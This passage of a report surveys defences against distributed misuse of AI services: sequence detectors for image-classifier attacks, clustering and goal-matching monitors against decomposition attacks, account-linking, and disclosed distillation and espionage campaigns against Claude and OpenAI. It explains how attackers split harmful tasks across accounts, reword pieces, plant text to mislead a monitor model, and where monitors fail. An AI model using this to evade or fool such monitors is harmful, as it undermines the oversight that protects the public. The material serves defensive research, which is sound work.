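Q = n(n + 2) · Σ ρₕ² / (n − h)

Here n is the number of queries in the sequence, and ρₕ is the correlation between confidence scores that are h queries apart. The sum runs over several values of h. If the scores have no pattern, all the correlations are close to zero and Q is small. The detector reports an attack if scores with no pattern would produce a Q at least that large less than 2.5 per cent of the time.

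Lee and colleagues tested the detector with five attacks, each on 20 pictures from CIFAR-10 and 20 from ImageNet. They hid the first 50 queries of each attack among 5,000 ordinary images and 2,000 camera stills, and ran Blacklight on the same queries for comparison. The table gives averages over the five attacks.

| Detector | CIFAR-10: true positives | CIFAR-10: false positives | ImageNet: true positives | ImageNet: false positives |
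|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-phase detector | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.06 |
| Blacklight, usual settings | 0.97 | 0.31 | 0.91 | 0.42 |
| Blacklight, tuned for this test | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.54 | 0.00 |

Most of Blacklight's false positives at its usual settings came from the camera stills. Tuning removed them, but Blacklight then missed a third to a half of the attack queries. The two-phase detector avoided this trade-off but needed more queries to react, about 20 on CIFAR-10 and 45 on ImageNet. That is early enough against attacks that take thousands of queries, but would leave little time to stop one that needed only a few dozen.

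Lee and colleagues describe the false-positive rate as at most 0.06, but 0.06 is the average for ImageNet, where the rate for individual attacks ranged from 0.03 to 0.09. They also define the rate inconsistently, first as the share of innocent queries that the detector flags and then, for this test, as the share of flagged queries that are innocent.

If the detector flags 6 per cent of innocent queries, a service that receives a million of them a day would get 60,000 false alarms. If that day's traffic also included 100 probes, only about one flagged query in 600 would belong to an attack. Under the other definition, if each test contained 1,000 attack queries and 7,000 innocent images, as the description suggests, the detector wrongly flagged about 64 images, or 0.9 per cent of the innocent ones. The same service would still get about 9,000 false alarms a day alongside the 100 probes.

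Both rates are too high for automatic bans, and 6 per cent is probably too high even for refusing queries. More than a quarter of the innocent images in the test were camera stills, so the rates might be lower for a service with few similar images and higher for one that analyses security footage.

A separate test gave more encouraging results on innocent near-copies. For each dataset, Lee and colleagues made 100 attack sequences and 300 innocent ones, each 50 queries long. A third of the innocent sequences were unrelated images, a third were noisy copies of one image, and a third were successive camera stills. The two-phase detector flagged every attack and none of the innocent sequences, while Blacklight at its usual settings flagged nearly all of the camera sequences.

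However, confidence scores can also follow a pattern when there is no attack. If someone walks slowly towards a camera, a classifier's confidence that the image shows a person may rise steadily, and the second phase could flag this as an attack. The larger test could not reveal this problem because Lee and colleagues shuffled the stills, which removed any natural trend. Only the 100 camera sequences for each dataset kept their order. The detector also repeats its check as a sequence grows, so a camera that runs all day creates many chances for a false alarm.

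Lee and colleagues also claim that the detector withstands adaptive attackers. They tested two adaptive attacks on 20 pictures from each dataset, and neither succeeded within 50,000 queries. The same attacks beat Blacklight on 35 and 55 per cent of the ImageNet pictures, but on none from CIFAR-10. Because each attack was tried on only 20 pictures per dataset, its true success rate against the detector could still be as high as 14 per cent.

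The test also covered only the similarity phase. The second phase can cancel an alarm but can't raise one that the similarity phase missed, so an attacker needs to evade only one of the two phases. Nobody in these tests tried to disguise the pattern in the confidence scores.

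## Grouping language-model requests by meaning across accounts

The requests in a decomposition attack may share almost no wording, so a defender who wants to pool them has to group them by meaning or even by purpose.

### Why the parts look unrelated

Most large tasks draw on several kinds of knowledge. In *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the harmless example of a robotics project split into separate questions about battery chemistry, motor torque and sensor calibration. None of these questions rewords another or has to mention a robot, but the answers all contribute to the same project. In a decomposition attack, someone splits up a forbidden task in the same way, so that the service never receives a request stating the goal.

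Models answer most questions of this kind. Liao and colleagues split each of 600 harmful goals into five neutral-sounding questions and put them to eight models, which fully refused about 3 per cent of the questions and partly refused another 7 per cent. GPT-5.2 partly refused 19 per cent, more than any other model, but a partial refusal can still contain useful pieces. In two model families, the larger models' answers tended to add up to more practical help. Four language models made that judgement, without testing whether the combined answers worked.

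Splitting a task does not always help the attacker. *Magnet* (2026) compared sending the same requests in one message, over one conversation and across several conversations. Refusals became less common as the requests were spread more widely, but on Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 the attacks did not succeed meaningfully more often. The benefit also depends on how capable the attacker's own model is. Brown and colleagues tested a weak model that could solve none of ten hard hacking exercises alone, and it solved 37 per cent when it gave disguised jobs to agents running a stronger model. A more capable model in the same coordinating role solved 90 per cent with or without the agents.

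### Clustering conversations after the fact

Anthropic, the company that makes the assistant Claude, built a system called Clio to study how people use Claude without having staff read their conversations. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe five steps:

1. A language model summarises each conversation, for example by stating its topic, and leaves out private details.
2. An embedding model turns each summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
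3. An algorithm called k-means sorts the lists into clusters. It assigns each list to the nearest of a fixed number of centres, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats.
4. A language model writes a title and description for each cluster.
5. The system arranges the clusters in a hierarchy that analysts can explore.

In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics, Clio recovered the right category 94 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent for guessing. Processing 100,000 conversations costs about $49.

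To protect privacy, Clio normally discards clusters that come from only a few accounts. Anthropic turns this rule off for safety investigations and lets a small number of authorised staff trace clusters back to accounts. In one cluster, many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but investigators found that the accounts were working together and removed them. In another cluster, many accounts used an identical, elaborate prompt structure to start sexually explicit role-play. Tamkin and colleagues say several of the attempts Clio found would have evaded simple text matching.

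These accounts were easy to group because they made many similar requests. The conversations in a small decomposition attack could instead each fall into a different large cluster, where none would stand out. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding rare behaviour, however serious, and that it may miss misuse spread subtly across requests to different models. Clio also works on past conversations, so the attacker may have finished by the time an analyst sees the cluster.

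Clusters can also reveal a single-event detector's errors. Tamkin and colleagues had a language model rate how concerning each conversation was, then compared each cluster's average rating with the share of its conversations that Anthropic's safety classifiers flagged. The two measures mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71, but the classifiers often flagged harmless requests for CV help and questions about the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures. Such errors are a particular problem for pooling because similar errors fall in the same cluster. Unless the defender corrects the scores first, a few hundred game players could push a cluster's total as high as a campaign would.

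Anthropic takes no automatic action based on Clio's clusters alone. Staff review them first, since some accounts in a suspicious cluster may be innocent.

### Clustering requests as they arrive

A defender who wants to stop an attack in progress has to group each request before the model answers it. Repeating a full clustering for every request would take far too long. With 100,000 stored conversations, comparing every pair would take about 5 billion comparisons. The 2026 monitor of Brown and colleagues keeps a running set of clusters instead and compares each new request only with their centres. If the 100,000 conversations form 1,000 clusters, that takes 1,000 comparisons. In full, the procedure outlined earlier has six steps:

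1. **Score.** A standard monitor, which sees only the current conversation, scores the request from 0 to 1.
2. **Embed.** An embedding model turns the request and the conversation so far into a list of numbers.
3. **Match.** The system finds the cluster centre most similar to this list. If even that centre is not similar enough, the request starts a new cluster. Otherwise it joins the existing one, and the centre moves slightly towards it.
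4. **Store.** Each cluster keeps its suspicious entries, sorted by score, with exact duplicates removed.
5. **Add up.** The system sums the k highest scores in the cluster.
6. **Escalate.** If the evidence is strong enough, a second language model reads the top k entries together with the current request and decides whether to allow or refuse it.

A cluster has to pass two tests before its contents reach the second model. If s₍₁₎ is the highest stored score, s₍₂₎ the next highest and so on, the tests are

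s₍₁₎ + s₍₂₎ + … + s₍ₖ₎ > H and s₍ₖ₎ > c

where H and c are thresholds that the researchers set on separate data. Suppose k is 5, H is 2 and c is 0.25. Scores of 0.5, 0.5, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.3 pass both tests, although none is alarming on its own. Scores of 0.95, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 have a slightly higher sum but fail the second test, because most of the sum comes from two entries. The second test therefore ensures that several requests contribute to the alarm. A single request can still reach the second model by another route, if its own score is high but not quite high enough for an outright refusal.

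Under its instructions, the second model should treat similar suspicious steps in different sessions as much stronger evidence than repetition within one session. It should not refuse a request merely for mentioning vulnerabilities or security exercises. It should refuse if the sessions together reveal a coherent attack, or if one of them contains a concrete attack step and was already suspicious.

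This design uses the sum only as a filter that takes little compute. A top-k sum can't distinguish five parts of one attack from five unrelated, slightly odd requests, but a language model given all five often can. The language model takes more compute, so it runs only on the small share of requests that the filter selects. Brown and colleagues found that the delay for about 99 per cent of traffic stayed close to that of the standard monitor alone.

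### How many campaigns it caught

Brown and colleagues tested the monitor on 50 distributed attacks on hacking exercises. They mixed each attack's conversations at random with innocent ones from coding agents and web chats, using either 10 or 100 innocent conversations for every attack conversation. They ran the test five times, drawing new innocent conversations each time. They counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused at least one of its harmful requests. The false-positive rate was the share of innocent conversations in which the monitor refused anything. Both monitors used GPT-4.1 mini.

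| Innocent conversations per attack conversation | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Innocent conversations with a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Clustering | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 100 | Clustering | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Clustering | 85.0% | 4.30% |
| 100 | Standard | 85.0% | 9.01% |

In the last two rows, both monitors catch 85 per cent of campaigns, but the standard one refuses roughly 2,450 of 27,200 innocent conversations, compared with roughly 1,170 for the other.

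The gain from clustering shrinks as innocent traffic grows. With 10 innocent conversations for each attack conversation, the clustering monitor caught about 85 per cent of campaigns while disturbing 2 to 3 per cent of innocent conversations. With 100, it had to disturb 4.3 per cent to catch the same share. More traffic should not affect the standard monitor's rates, because it scores each conversation separately. The clustering monitor probably does worse because a cluster that receives ten times as many innocent entries will have more high scores by chance, and these can displace the campaign's entries from the top k. On a large service, attack conversations could make up far less than the 1 per cent in this test, so the gain could shrink further.

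The difference at 1.47 per cent is about five campaigns in 50. Drawing new innocent traffic five times shows that the result does not depend on one lucky sample, but the 50 attacks were the same each time, and a different set could give a noticeably larger or smaller gap. The innocent traffic came mostly from ordinary programming and web tasks, so a service with many security professionals among its customers would probably get more false refusals. The second model's instructions include a warning that the test policy can block legitimate defensive work.

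Early detection also matters, because a refusal does little good once the attacker has finished. With only the standard monitor in place, distributed attackers could take more than twice as many actions before detection as attackers who split an attack up within a single conversation. The distributed attackers could carry out essentially the whole attack, whereas the monitor caught the single-conversation attackers, on average, while they were still gaining access.

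Brown and colleagues say that clustering detects campaigns about 30 per cent earlier. The figure comes from a measure they call TTD₉₉, which was 25.4 harmful steps for the clustering monitor and 37.2 for the standard one. They do not define the subscript, but it presumably means the 99th percentile across campaigns. A missed campaign counts as detected at its end. At this setting, the clustering monitor missed 15 per cent of campaigns and the standard one 32 per cent. The 30 per cent figure may therefore reflect how long the missed campaigns lasted more than how quickly the monitor caught the others.

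### Two months of trial attacks

Six people then spent two months attacking successive versions of the monitor. They made more than 100,000 attempts in 2,985 sessions under 1,159 user names. Unlike most real attackers, they could see the suspicion scores and cluster assignments, and could clear the monitor's memory and start again.

They exposed the two weaknesses mentioned earlier. Differences in wording scattered campaigns over neighbouring clusters, which delayed review, and ambiguous entries left in the clusters kept causing false alarms. Matching each request to several related clusters addresses the first weakness by collecting more of the campaign, but it also brings in more innocent entries. To reduce the false alarms, Brown and colleagues removed duplicates and showed the second model only the highest-scoring entries.

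The monitor also caught jailbreak attempts, which it was not designed to detect. People attempting them usually reuse variants of the same prompt, even when they switch accounts, so their failed attempts collect in the same cluster. For both jailbreaks and distributed attacks, the monitor flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up in other sessions. A long history within one conversation helped much less, as the share flagged rose over the first few thousand tokens (the word fragments that models process) and then levelled off.

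Some attackers tried to mislead the second model directly by planting text in the conversations it would read. The monitor caught 528 of 644 such sessions, or 82 per cent. Pooling exposes the monitor to this attack because it has to read other people's conversations. Brown and colleagues accept that an attacker who puts enough effort into disguise can still hide evidence and complete part of a task.

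### Grouping by goal instead of topic

General-purpose embeddings worked reasonably well for Brown and colleagues because the parts of a hacking task usually concern the same target and often the same files. Questions like those about batteries and motors don't overlap in this way. In *TwinGate*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) trained an embedding model to group such questions by the goal they serve. Their detector uses only the text of the requests, not account names, network addresses or session records, so switching accounts gives an attacker no advantage.

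The researchers started with 8,681 harmful goals from public test sets and had three language models split each into harmless-looking pieces. They kept only the splits in which every piece passed as safe and the combined answers were harmful and usable. They also split about 250,000 harmless tasks with the same three models and added about 600,000 unrelated harmless requests.

During training, each piece i of a harmful goal contributes this loss:

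−(1/|P|) · Σₚ log [ exp(zᵢ·zₚ/t) / Σⱼ exp(zᵢ·zⱼ/t) ]

Here z is the list of numbers the encoder gives a request, and zᵢ·zₚ measures how similar two lists are. P contains the other pieces of the same goal in the training batch, j runs over every other request in the batch, and t is a constant. The loss falls when pieces of the same goal get similar lists and rises when other requests get lists close to theirs. Innocent requests are never in P, so training pushes them away from harmful clusters but doesn't pull them together. When Sun and colleagues let innocent tasks form clusters too, performance collapsed.

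P also includes the original harmful request, which links pieces that have nothing obvious in common. If the encoder places two pieces each within 20 degrees of the full request, they can be at most 40 degrees apart. Leaving the full request out of training made the detector substantially worse. The test traffic never contained the full request, since an attacker would not send it.

This encoder alone would cause a serious problem on a real service. The detector blocks a request if its list is close enough to that of any earlier request, and a repeated request always matches itself perfectly. The second person to ask for a common recipe would be blocked. Sun and colleagues therefore added a second encoder, which they did not train on attacks and which compares only the ordinary meaning of requests. The detector works as follows:

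1. The untrained encoder looks for an earlier request with nearly the same meaning. If it finds one, the new request gets the same verdict as that one.
2. If not, the trained encoder looks for an earlier request that seems to serve the same goal. If it finds one above a set similarity, the detector blocks the new request.
3. The detector stores both lists and the verdict for future comparisons.

Removing the second encoder lowered performance markedly even on test data with no repeated requests. The drop would be much larger on real traffic, which contains many repeats. The detector also did far worse when Sun and colleagues replaced the trained encoder with a general-purpose model of nearly a billion parameters. Liao and colleagues had a similar result with a different design, which retrieves earlier requests that may serve the same goal and passes them to a safety classifier along with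 the new request. Their small encoder, trained to match goals, found related requests better than much larger general-purpose encoders.

### What TwinGate caught, and on what data

TwinGate caught more than 76 per cent of harmful goals while blocking fewer than 0.2 per cent of innocent requests. It counts a goal as caught if it blocks at least one piece, but the first piece normally gets through because the detector has nothing to compare it with. Sun and colleagues also tested what happened when a block required more than one earlier match, keeping false positives below 0.2 per cent of innocent requests:

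| Earlier matches required | Goals caught | Average position of first blocked piece |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77% | 2.65 |
| 2 | 73% | 3.40 |
| 3 | 51% | 4.11 |

When one match is required, the attacker gets an average of 1.65 answers before the first block. Requiring more matches lets the attacker get more answers and catches fewer attacks, since some attacks have too few pieces to produce the extra matches.

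The 0.2 per cent false-alarm rate is a share of requests, while the clustering monitor's 1.47 per cent is a share of conversations, so the two are not directly comparable. If false alarms occur independently, the per-request rate would disturb about 2 per cent of ten-request conversations and 4 per cent of twenty-request ones. The two detectors therefore disturb innocent users about equally often, though on very different traffic.

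For comparison, Sun and colleagues tested a detector that reads a fixed window of recent requests. It caught a similar share of attacks but blocked more than 10 per cent of innocent requests. Its designers meant it for one user's conversation, so it was at a disadvantage in a mixed stream from many users.

In live tests, an automated attacker that succeeded 99 per cent of the time with no defence succeeded only 9 per cent of the time against TwinGate. This is lower than the detector's miss rate on fixed attacks would suggest, because the attacker's failed attempts remained in the store and gave later ones more to match. Rewording every piece raised the success rate to 16 per cent, and using the encoder's internals to move requests apart raised it to 18 per cent. (*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* later re-tested adapted versions of TwinGate and the clustering monitor, with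 much worse results for the defender, which a later section covers.)

The test data probably made the task easier than real traffic would. Sun and colleagues removed any innocent request that its original dataset marked as potentially unsafe or that a safety classifier flagged. This was sensible for training, but it excluded requests from many of the people a detector is most likely to block by mistake, such as a nurse asking about overdoses or a locksmith asking about locks. They therefore measured the false-positive rate mostly on uncontroversial requests.

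The harmful pieces may also have had a recognisable style. The same three models split both harmful and innocent tasks, but the harmful ones also went through an attack program that searched for splits that worked. The encoder could have learned patterns in that program's output as well as the goals of the tasks. Sun and colleagues found only a small drop in performance when they tested on pieces from a language model left out of training, but those pieces came from the same attack program.

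The test stream also contained hundreds of harmful goals, and a block counted as a detection no matter which earlier request triggered it, so pieces of one attack could have helped expose another on a similar subject. A service facing a single campaign would benefit less from this overlap.

Both encoders are small, and on four graphics processors the detector handled more than 1,700 requests a second, compared with about 200 for the larger models tested. Memory is more of a constraint, because one processor can store only about 6 million past requests before searches slow sharply, and at full speed that many arrive in about an hour. To save memory, Sun and colleagues merge similar old requests into one entry. Even when they spaced the pieces of each attack as far apart as possible, the detector still performed well with room for only a quarter of all requests, but it did much worse with room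 for a tenth. If room for a quarter is also enough on a service with a million requests a day, 6 million entries would cover about 24 days.

### Reading a group once it is complete

After requests have been grouped, a monitor still has to detect any attack in them. The October 2026 benchmark by Pramod and colleagues tests this second step almost separately, because each of its decomposition attacks takes place in a single conversation between a user and an AI agent, so the requests are already perfectly grouped. The benchmark has 582 harmful tasks, each split into three to thirteen requests, and 583 innocent ones for comparison.

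The four monitors in the table all use the same language model, Gemma 4. The third column gives the share of attacks caught when the monitor may flag up to 10 per cent of innocent conversations. The last column gives the share in which the first flag came at a useful time, after the agent first committed to something harmful and before it carried out the overall goal.

| What the monitor reads and judges | AUC | Attacks caught | First flag at a useful time |
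|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message alone | 0.904 | 78% | 33% |
| The whole conversation, judging the requests together | 0.960 | 96% | 17% |
| The whole conversation, judging the agent's latest action | 0.952 | 94% | 43% |
| Quotations that a first model picks from the conversation | 0.953 | 93% | 50% |

Reading the pieces together cut the share of missed attacks from 22 per cent to as little as 4 per cent. Even a small model, with 2 billion parameters, reached AUCs of at least 0.90. Once a service has gathered the pieces of a decomposition attack in one place, it does not seem to need an especially capable monitor to recognise the attack. The allowance of 10 per cent is generous, though, and a language model wrote all the agents' messages and tool results, so real conversations may be harder.

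The monitor that caught the most attacks often flagged them at the wrong time. Nearly all the badly timed flags came too early, often on preparatory steps that did no direct harm. Some were only technically early, because the monitor flagged the user's request just before the agent acted on it. Early flags are useful to a defender who wants to watch a group more closely, but they are weak grounds for ending someone's session. The last two columns may use different thresholds, and Pramod and colleagues chose the thresholds for timing on the test data itself. Choosing them on separate data lowered the timing scores by about 12 percentage points on average.

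Monitors also flagged conversations in which the agent did no harm. Pramod and colleagues copied the harmful conversations but had the agent refuse at the first harmful step. Most of the models they tried still flagged 28 to 48 per cent of these copies, even when judging the agent's actions. A pooling detector that stored those flags would count refused requests towards a cluster's total. Whether it should depends on the detector's purpose, since a refused request does no damage but may still be one of a campaign's probes.

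When a coordinating agent splits a task among several others, Pramod and colleagues suggest monitoring the coordinator's own conversation, because it contains every piece. A service can do this only if the coordinator runs on its systems. In Brown and colleagues' tests, the monitor covered only the agents doing the pieces, and in the espionage campaign that Anthropic reported, the coordinating software was outside Claude. Without the coordinator's conversation, the defender has to work out which requests belong together from their text, or from other evidence linking the accounts, such as payment or network data.

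## Linking accounts to one actor in real campaigns

An actor running a campaign has to open accounts, pay for them, connect from somewhere and use software to send requests. These steps leave records that can link the accounts even when the text of the requests does not.

Companies that sell access to language models used such records in many of the cases they disclosed in 2025 and 2026. Most of these cases involved distillation, in which firms allegedly copied a competitor's model without permission by training their own on its answers. Few were evasion attacks. The detection problem is much the same, because the operator spreads ordinary-looking requests over many accounts. But distillation usually takes thousands or millions of requests, while an evasion campaign may need only a few dozen, so a method that catches distillation may be too slow to catch evasion.

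### Evidence that links accounts

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) lists the main evidence: IP addresses, request metadata, the infrastructure behind the traffic and, in some cases, other companies' observations of the same actors on their own services. The accounts that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of traffic at coordinated times, which suggested that someone was balancing the load between them.

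Innocent accounts share such features too. A university may put thousands of students behind one IP address, and a company card may pay for a whole department's accounts. Hundreds of people may sign up in the same hour after a conference talk. Shared software is weak evidence of a common owner if the software is popular. According to ASIS International's *Distillation AI Systems*, a congressional committee found that users had made about 11,000 modified copies of two open-source relay tools, which spread requests over many accounts.

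Several kinds of evidence together are more convincing than one. Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, mentions that Microsoft removed 119 malicious browser extensions from its store. More than 90 developer accounts had published them, but the extensions shared infrastructure and parts of their code.

As with suspicion scores, a likelihood ratio measures the strength of a link, here by comparing how often two accounts of the same actor share a feature with how often two unrelated accounts do. Suppose one actor runs 1,000 of a service's million accounts. Two accounts picked at random then have about a one-in-a-million chance of both being the actor's. If pairs of the actor's accounts share a payment card 100,000 times as often as unrelated pairs do, two accounts with the same card are still ten times as likely to be unrelated as to both be the actor's. If the two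 accounts also signed up within the same hour, and the actor's pairs do so 500 times as often as unrelated pairs, the odds become 50 to 1 that the actor runs both.

Multiplying the ratios assumes that the two coincidences are independent among innocent accounts, which they may not be. For example, an employer setting up accounts for new staff can create them all in the same hour and pay with the same card.

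### From links to groups

A defender can build a graph by treating accounts as points and drawing a line between any two with a strong enough link. Each connected component of the graph is a set of accounts that these lines join, directly or through other accounts. If accounts A and B share a card, and B and C share a device, all three are in one component, even though A and C have nothing in common. The defender then pools the suspicion scores of all the accounts in each component.

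A single false link can make an attack much harder to detect. If it joins the 100 weak probes from the earlier example to a component with 900 innocent events, those events dilute the signal and the detection rate falls from 75 to 8 per cent.

False links also become much more harmful once accounts have more than one each on average. If false links fall at random, components stay small below that threshold, but at an average of 1.5, about 58 per cent of all accounts on the service end up in a single component. With a million accounts, a false match in one pair out of every million is enough to reach the threshold.

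The same arithmetic can help the defender. If a campaign's 1,000 accounts average two genuine links each, and these also fall at random, about 800 of the accounts end up in one component, so the defender can miss most of the links and still find most of the campaign. If they average only half a link each, the campaign breaks into small pieces. In practice, genuine links tend to come in clumps, which can be worse for the defender. An actor who uses each of 20 cards for 50 different accounts creates 20 separate components unless other evidence connects them.

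To reduce false links, the defender can ignore any feature that a very large number of accounts share, or require two kinds of evidence before linking two accounts. Both rules discard some genuine links.

### What a fresh identity costs

Bans and per-account limits deter an attacker only if replacing an account is expensive. Sybil accounts add a cost to each request equal to the price of an account divided by the number of requests it sends before the service bans it. A $5 account adds half a cent per request if it lasts for 1,000 requests, but 10 cents if the service bans it after 50. The best attack on Chen and colleagues' image detector used up about 97 accounts for each adversarial image, which would cost about $10 at 10 cents per account and $970 at $10 per account.

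Uren describes a market that keeps these prices low for language models. Drawing on a profile by the writer Zilan Qian, he says suppliers help customers in mainland China use American models that aren't available there. They register accounts in bulk, provide foreign phone numbers for verification and accept local payments. When a service checks identity documents, they produce fake ones. If that fails, agents travel to low-income countries and recruit real people to pass the check in person.

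Proxies called transfer stations pass customers' requests to the model and disguise where the requests come from. Some customers pay 70 to 90 per cent less than the official price. Transfer stations can afford this partly because they collect the free credits that services give to new accounts, so a new identity may make them money rather than cost them any. They also sell records of their customers' conversations to model developers. Some cheat customers by charging for a leading model and supplying a cheaper one.

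Many of the buyers are students, programmers and hobbyists with no interest in copying a model. Their payments help cover the cost of the accounts, so an attacker who uses the same market doesn't bear it alone. Uren expects the market to adjust to any restriction short of an outright ban.

Linking accounts can make identities more expensive. The cheapest way to run thousands of accounts is to reuse cards, connections and software, but every reuse gives the defender another possible link. An operator who wants to avoid these links has to buy more of all three. Stricter sign-up checks also raise the price, but honest customers have to go through them too.

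### Campaigns against Claude

The three developers in Anthropic's February report allegedly made more than 16 million exchanges (a request and its answer) with Claude across 24,000 accounts, or about 670 per account. Anthropic does not give the length of the campaigns, but over a month that would be about 22 exchanges a day per account, which a programmer could easily reach with a coding assistant.

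Anthropic attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. It says it used request metadata to identify particular researchers at DeepSeek, and that metadata from Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior staff there. Moonshot used several types of account and reached Claude by different routes, which made the accounts harder to recognise as one operation. The timing of MiniMax's traffic also matched the company's published product plans.

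Anthropic found the MiniMax campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new model, nearly half of the campaign's traffic moved to it within 24 hours. A synchronised switch like this is itself evidence of coordination, although many ordinary customers also move quickly to a new model. In response to the three campaigns, Anthropic built tools to detect coordinated accounts, shared indicators with other companies and tightened checks on the educational, research and start-up accounts that fraudsters used most.

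A larger case followed in June. *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of illicitly accessing Claude AI model* (Avcioglu, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report on a letter that Anthropic sent to two US senators on 10 June. In the letter, Anthropic accused operators linked to the Chinese technology company Alibaba of making 28.8 million exchanges through nearly 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. The letter came only five days after the last exchange, but the campaign had been running for about six weeks.

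Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, published in September 2026, attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba. Even if all 28.8 million exchanges in the letter fell within that period, the other 122 million would have to fit into the eight weeks after 5 June, at a daily average more than three times as high as before. Either the traffic grew that much, or Anthropic later linked accounts to Alibaba that it had missed or counted differently in June.

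The September report also describes the operators' pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, which used disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and residential proxies, which route traffic through home internet connections. When Anthropic banned the whole pool, the operators quickly moved to a second one. Anthropic says it now tries to trace such accounts to an organisation instead of banning them one by one. This can remove many accounts at once, but only those the defender has managed to link, as the second pool shows.

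### OpenAI's July campaign

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI disclosed an attempt to extract its models' hidden reasoning, the internal record of how they work through a task. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* dates the earliest activity to the first week of July. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*, the volume was low at first, but on 24 and 25 July OpenAI saw 16,000 requests with a recognisable extraction pattern from more than 4,000 users. OpenAI followed related patterns in the prompts to a cluster of more than 15,000 users, which it had fully disrupted by 28 July.

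The users in the spike sent about four of these requests each, so a limit on requests per account would not have helped. The pattern in the text made it possible to pool the requests, as with the jailbreak attempts that formed one cluster in Brown and colleagues' trials. But similar prompts do not prove a common owner. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* notes that independent researchers were testing a related weakness in early July, before reporting it to the companies. OpenAI attributed a core cluster of the activity to people associated with Moonshot, but said it was unclear whether all the operators were a single actor.

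OpenAI banned or restricted fraudulent accounts, strengthened its sign-up controls and blocked a method of recovering another user's hidden reasoning. It also worked with outside providers whose services had carried some of the traffic.

The next table gives rough averages for several campaigns. These averages are valid only if the published numbers of accounts and exchanges cover the same traffic, and some accounts may have been far busier than average.

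| Campaign | Accounts | Exchanges | Days | Exchanges per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's July spike | 4,000 | 16,000 | 2 | 2 |
| Moonshot, customer requests sent to Claude | 5,380 | 300,000 | 10 | 6 |
| Xiaomi | 1,500 | 400,000 | 20 | 13 |
| Alibaba, June letter | 25,000 | 28.8 million | 45 | 26 |
| Zhipu, processing of reasoning records | 273 | 770,609 | 10 | 280 |
| Alibaba, busiest day | 3,500 | 3 million | 1 | 860 |

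The first four averages would be normal for a single customer. A check on each account's volume might catch the last two, especially if the accounts were new. For comparison, an evasion campaign of 100 probes spread over 50 accounts would add only two requests to each account in total.

### One network with several customers

Evidence that links accounts often identifies their operator, who may be a reseller with many customers. In February, Anthropic described one proxy network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at a time and mixed distillation requests with unrelated ones. Some of the accounts in the Alibaba case also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. A graph based on payment cards and connections would put all this traffic in one component. To separate the customers, the defender also needs evidence from the requests, such as the fixed prompt that Alibaba's operators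 inserted into each one.

Many of the requests also came from people who didn't know Claude was answering them. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and presented its answers as their own. These were ordinary requests from real people, so a detector that looked for artificial-sounding prompts might not flag them.

An account used in an attack can also belong to a victim. In one group of extortion cases from the September report, criminals stole the key to a company's AI account and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Treating the company as the attacker would be wrong, even though linking its account to the attack would be correct.

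### Espionage, weapons and influence

The espionage campaign described earlier, which Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, is closer to a decomposition attack. Linking the accounts to one owner would not have been enough to detect it, because defenders also had to recognize the common purpose behind separate sessions. Anthropic said in September 2026 that every class of attacker it had investigated since then, from state services to individuals, had adopted the same way of working.

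unwire.hk's *Anthropic 揭 7 大 Claude 濫用類別 由網絡攻擊到導彈研發* (2026) summarises a similar case from Yemen in the September report. A group working on rockets and missiles spread its programming tasks over separate conversations so that no single prompt would reveal the whole project. Anthropic's safeguards blocked some requests but not others. The group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and Anthropic found no evidence that the group had produced a working weapon.

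In other cases the links are looser. The extortionists with the stolen key appeared to work separately and used their own tools, but Anthropic concluded from their methods and aims that they were part of one operation. OpenAI's *"Tech and Tariffs" Campaign* (2026) describes an influence campaign about US technology policy in which the accounts wrote their prompts in Simplified Chinese and connected through VPNs, which hide a user's location. Many innocent people do both, so these two facts alone would be very weak evidence that the accounts were linked. OpenAI banned the accounts and said they were likely of Chinese origin.

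### Denials and missing error rates

None of the three companies that Anthropic accused in February had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the story. Alibaba had not replied to the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* when *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) was published. The article quotes Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who said the accusation was meant to hold back China's technology. Anthropic later accused SenseTime of buying records of other people's conversations with Claude.

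Moonshot denied in July making its Kimi K3 model by distillation, Tom's Hardware reports. That month, Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* that outside researchers saw a lack of evidence for the claims. The denial concerns how Moonshot trained one model, so even if it is true, it does not establish who ran the accounts.

In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, published in September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) sided with the companies and accused six Chinese firms of systematic copying since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. According to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), China's commerce ministry replied that the claims were groundless and that developers everywhere,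 including American ones, use distillation. It also threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese firms.
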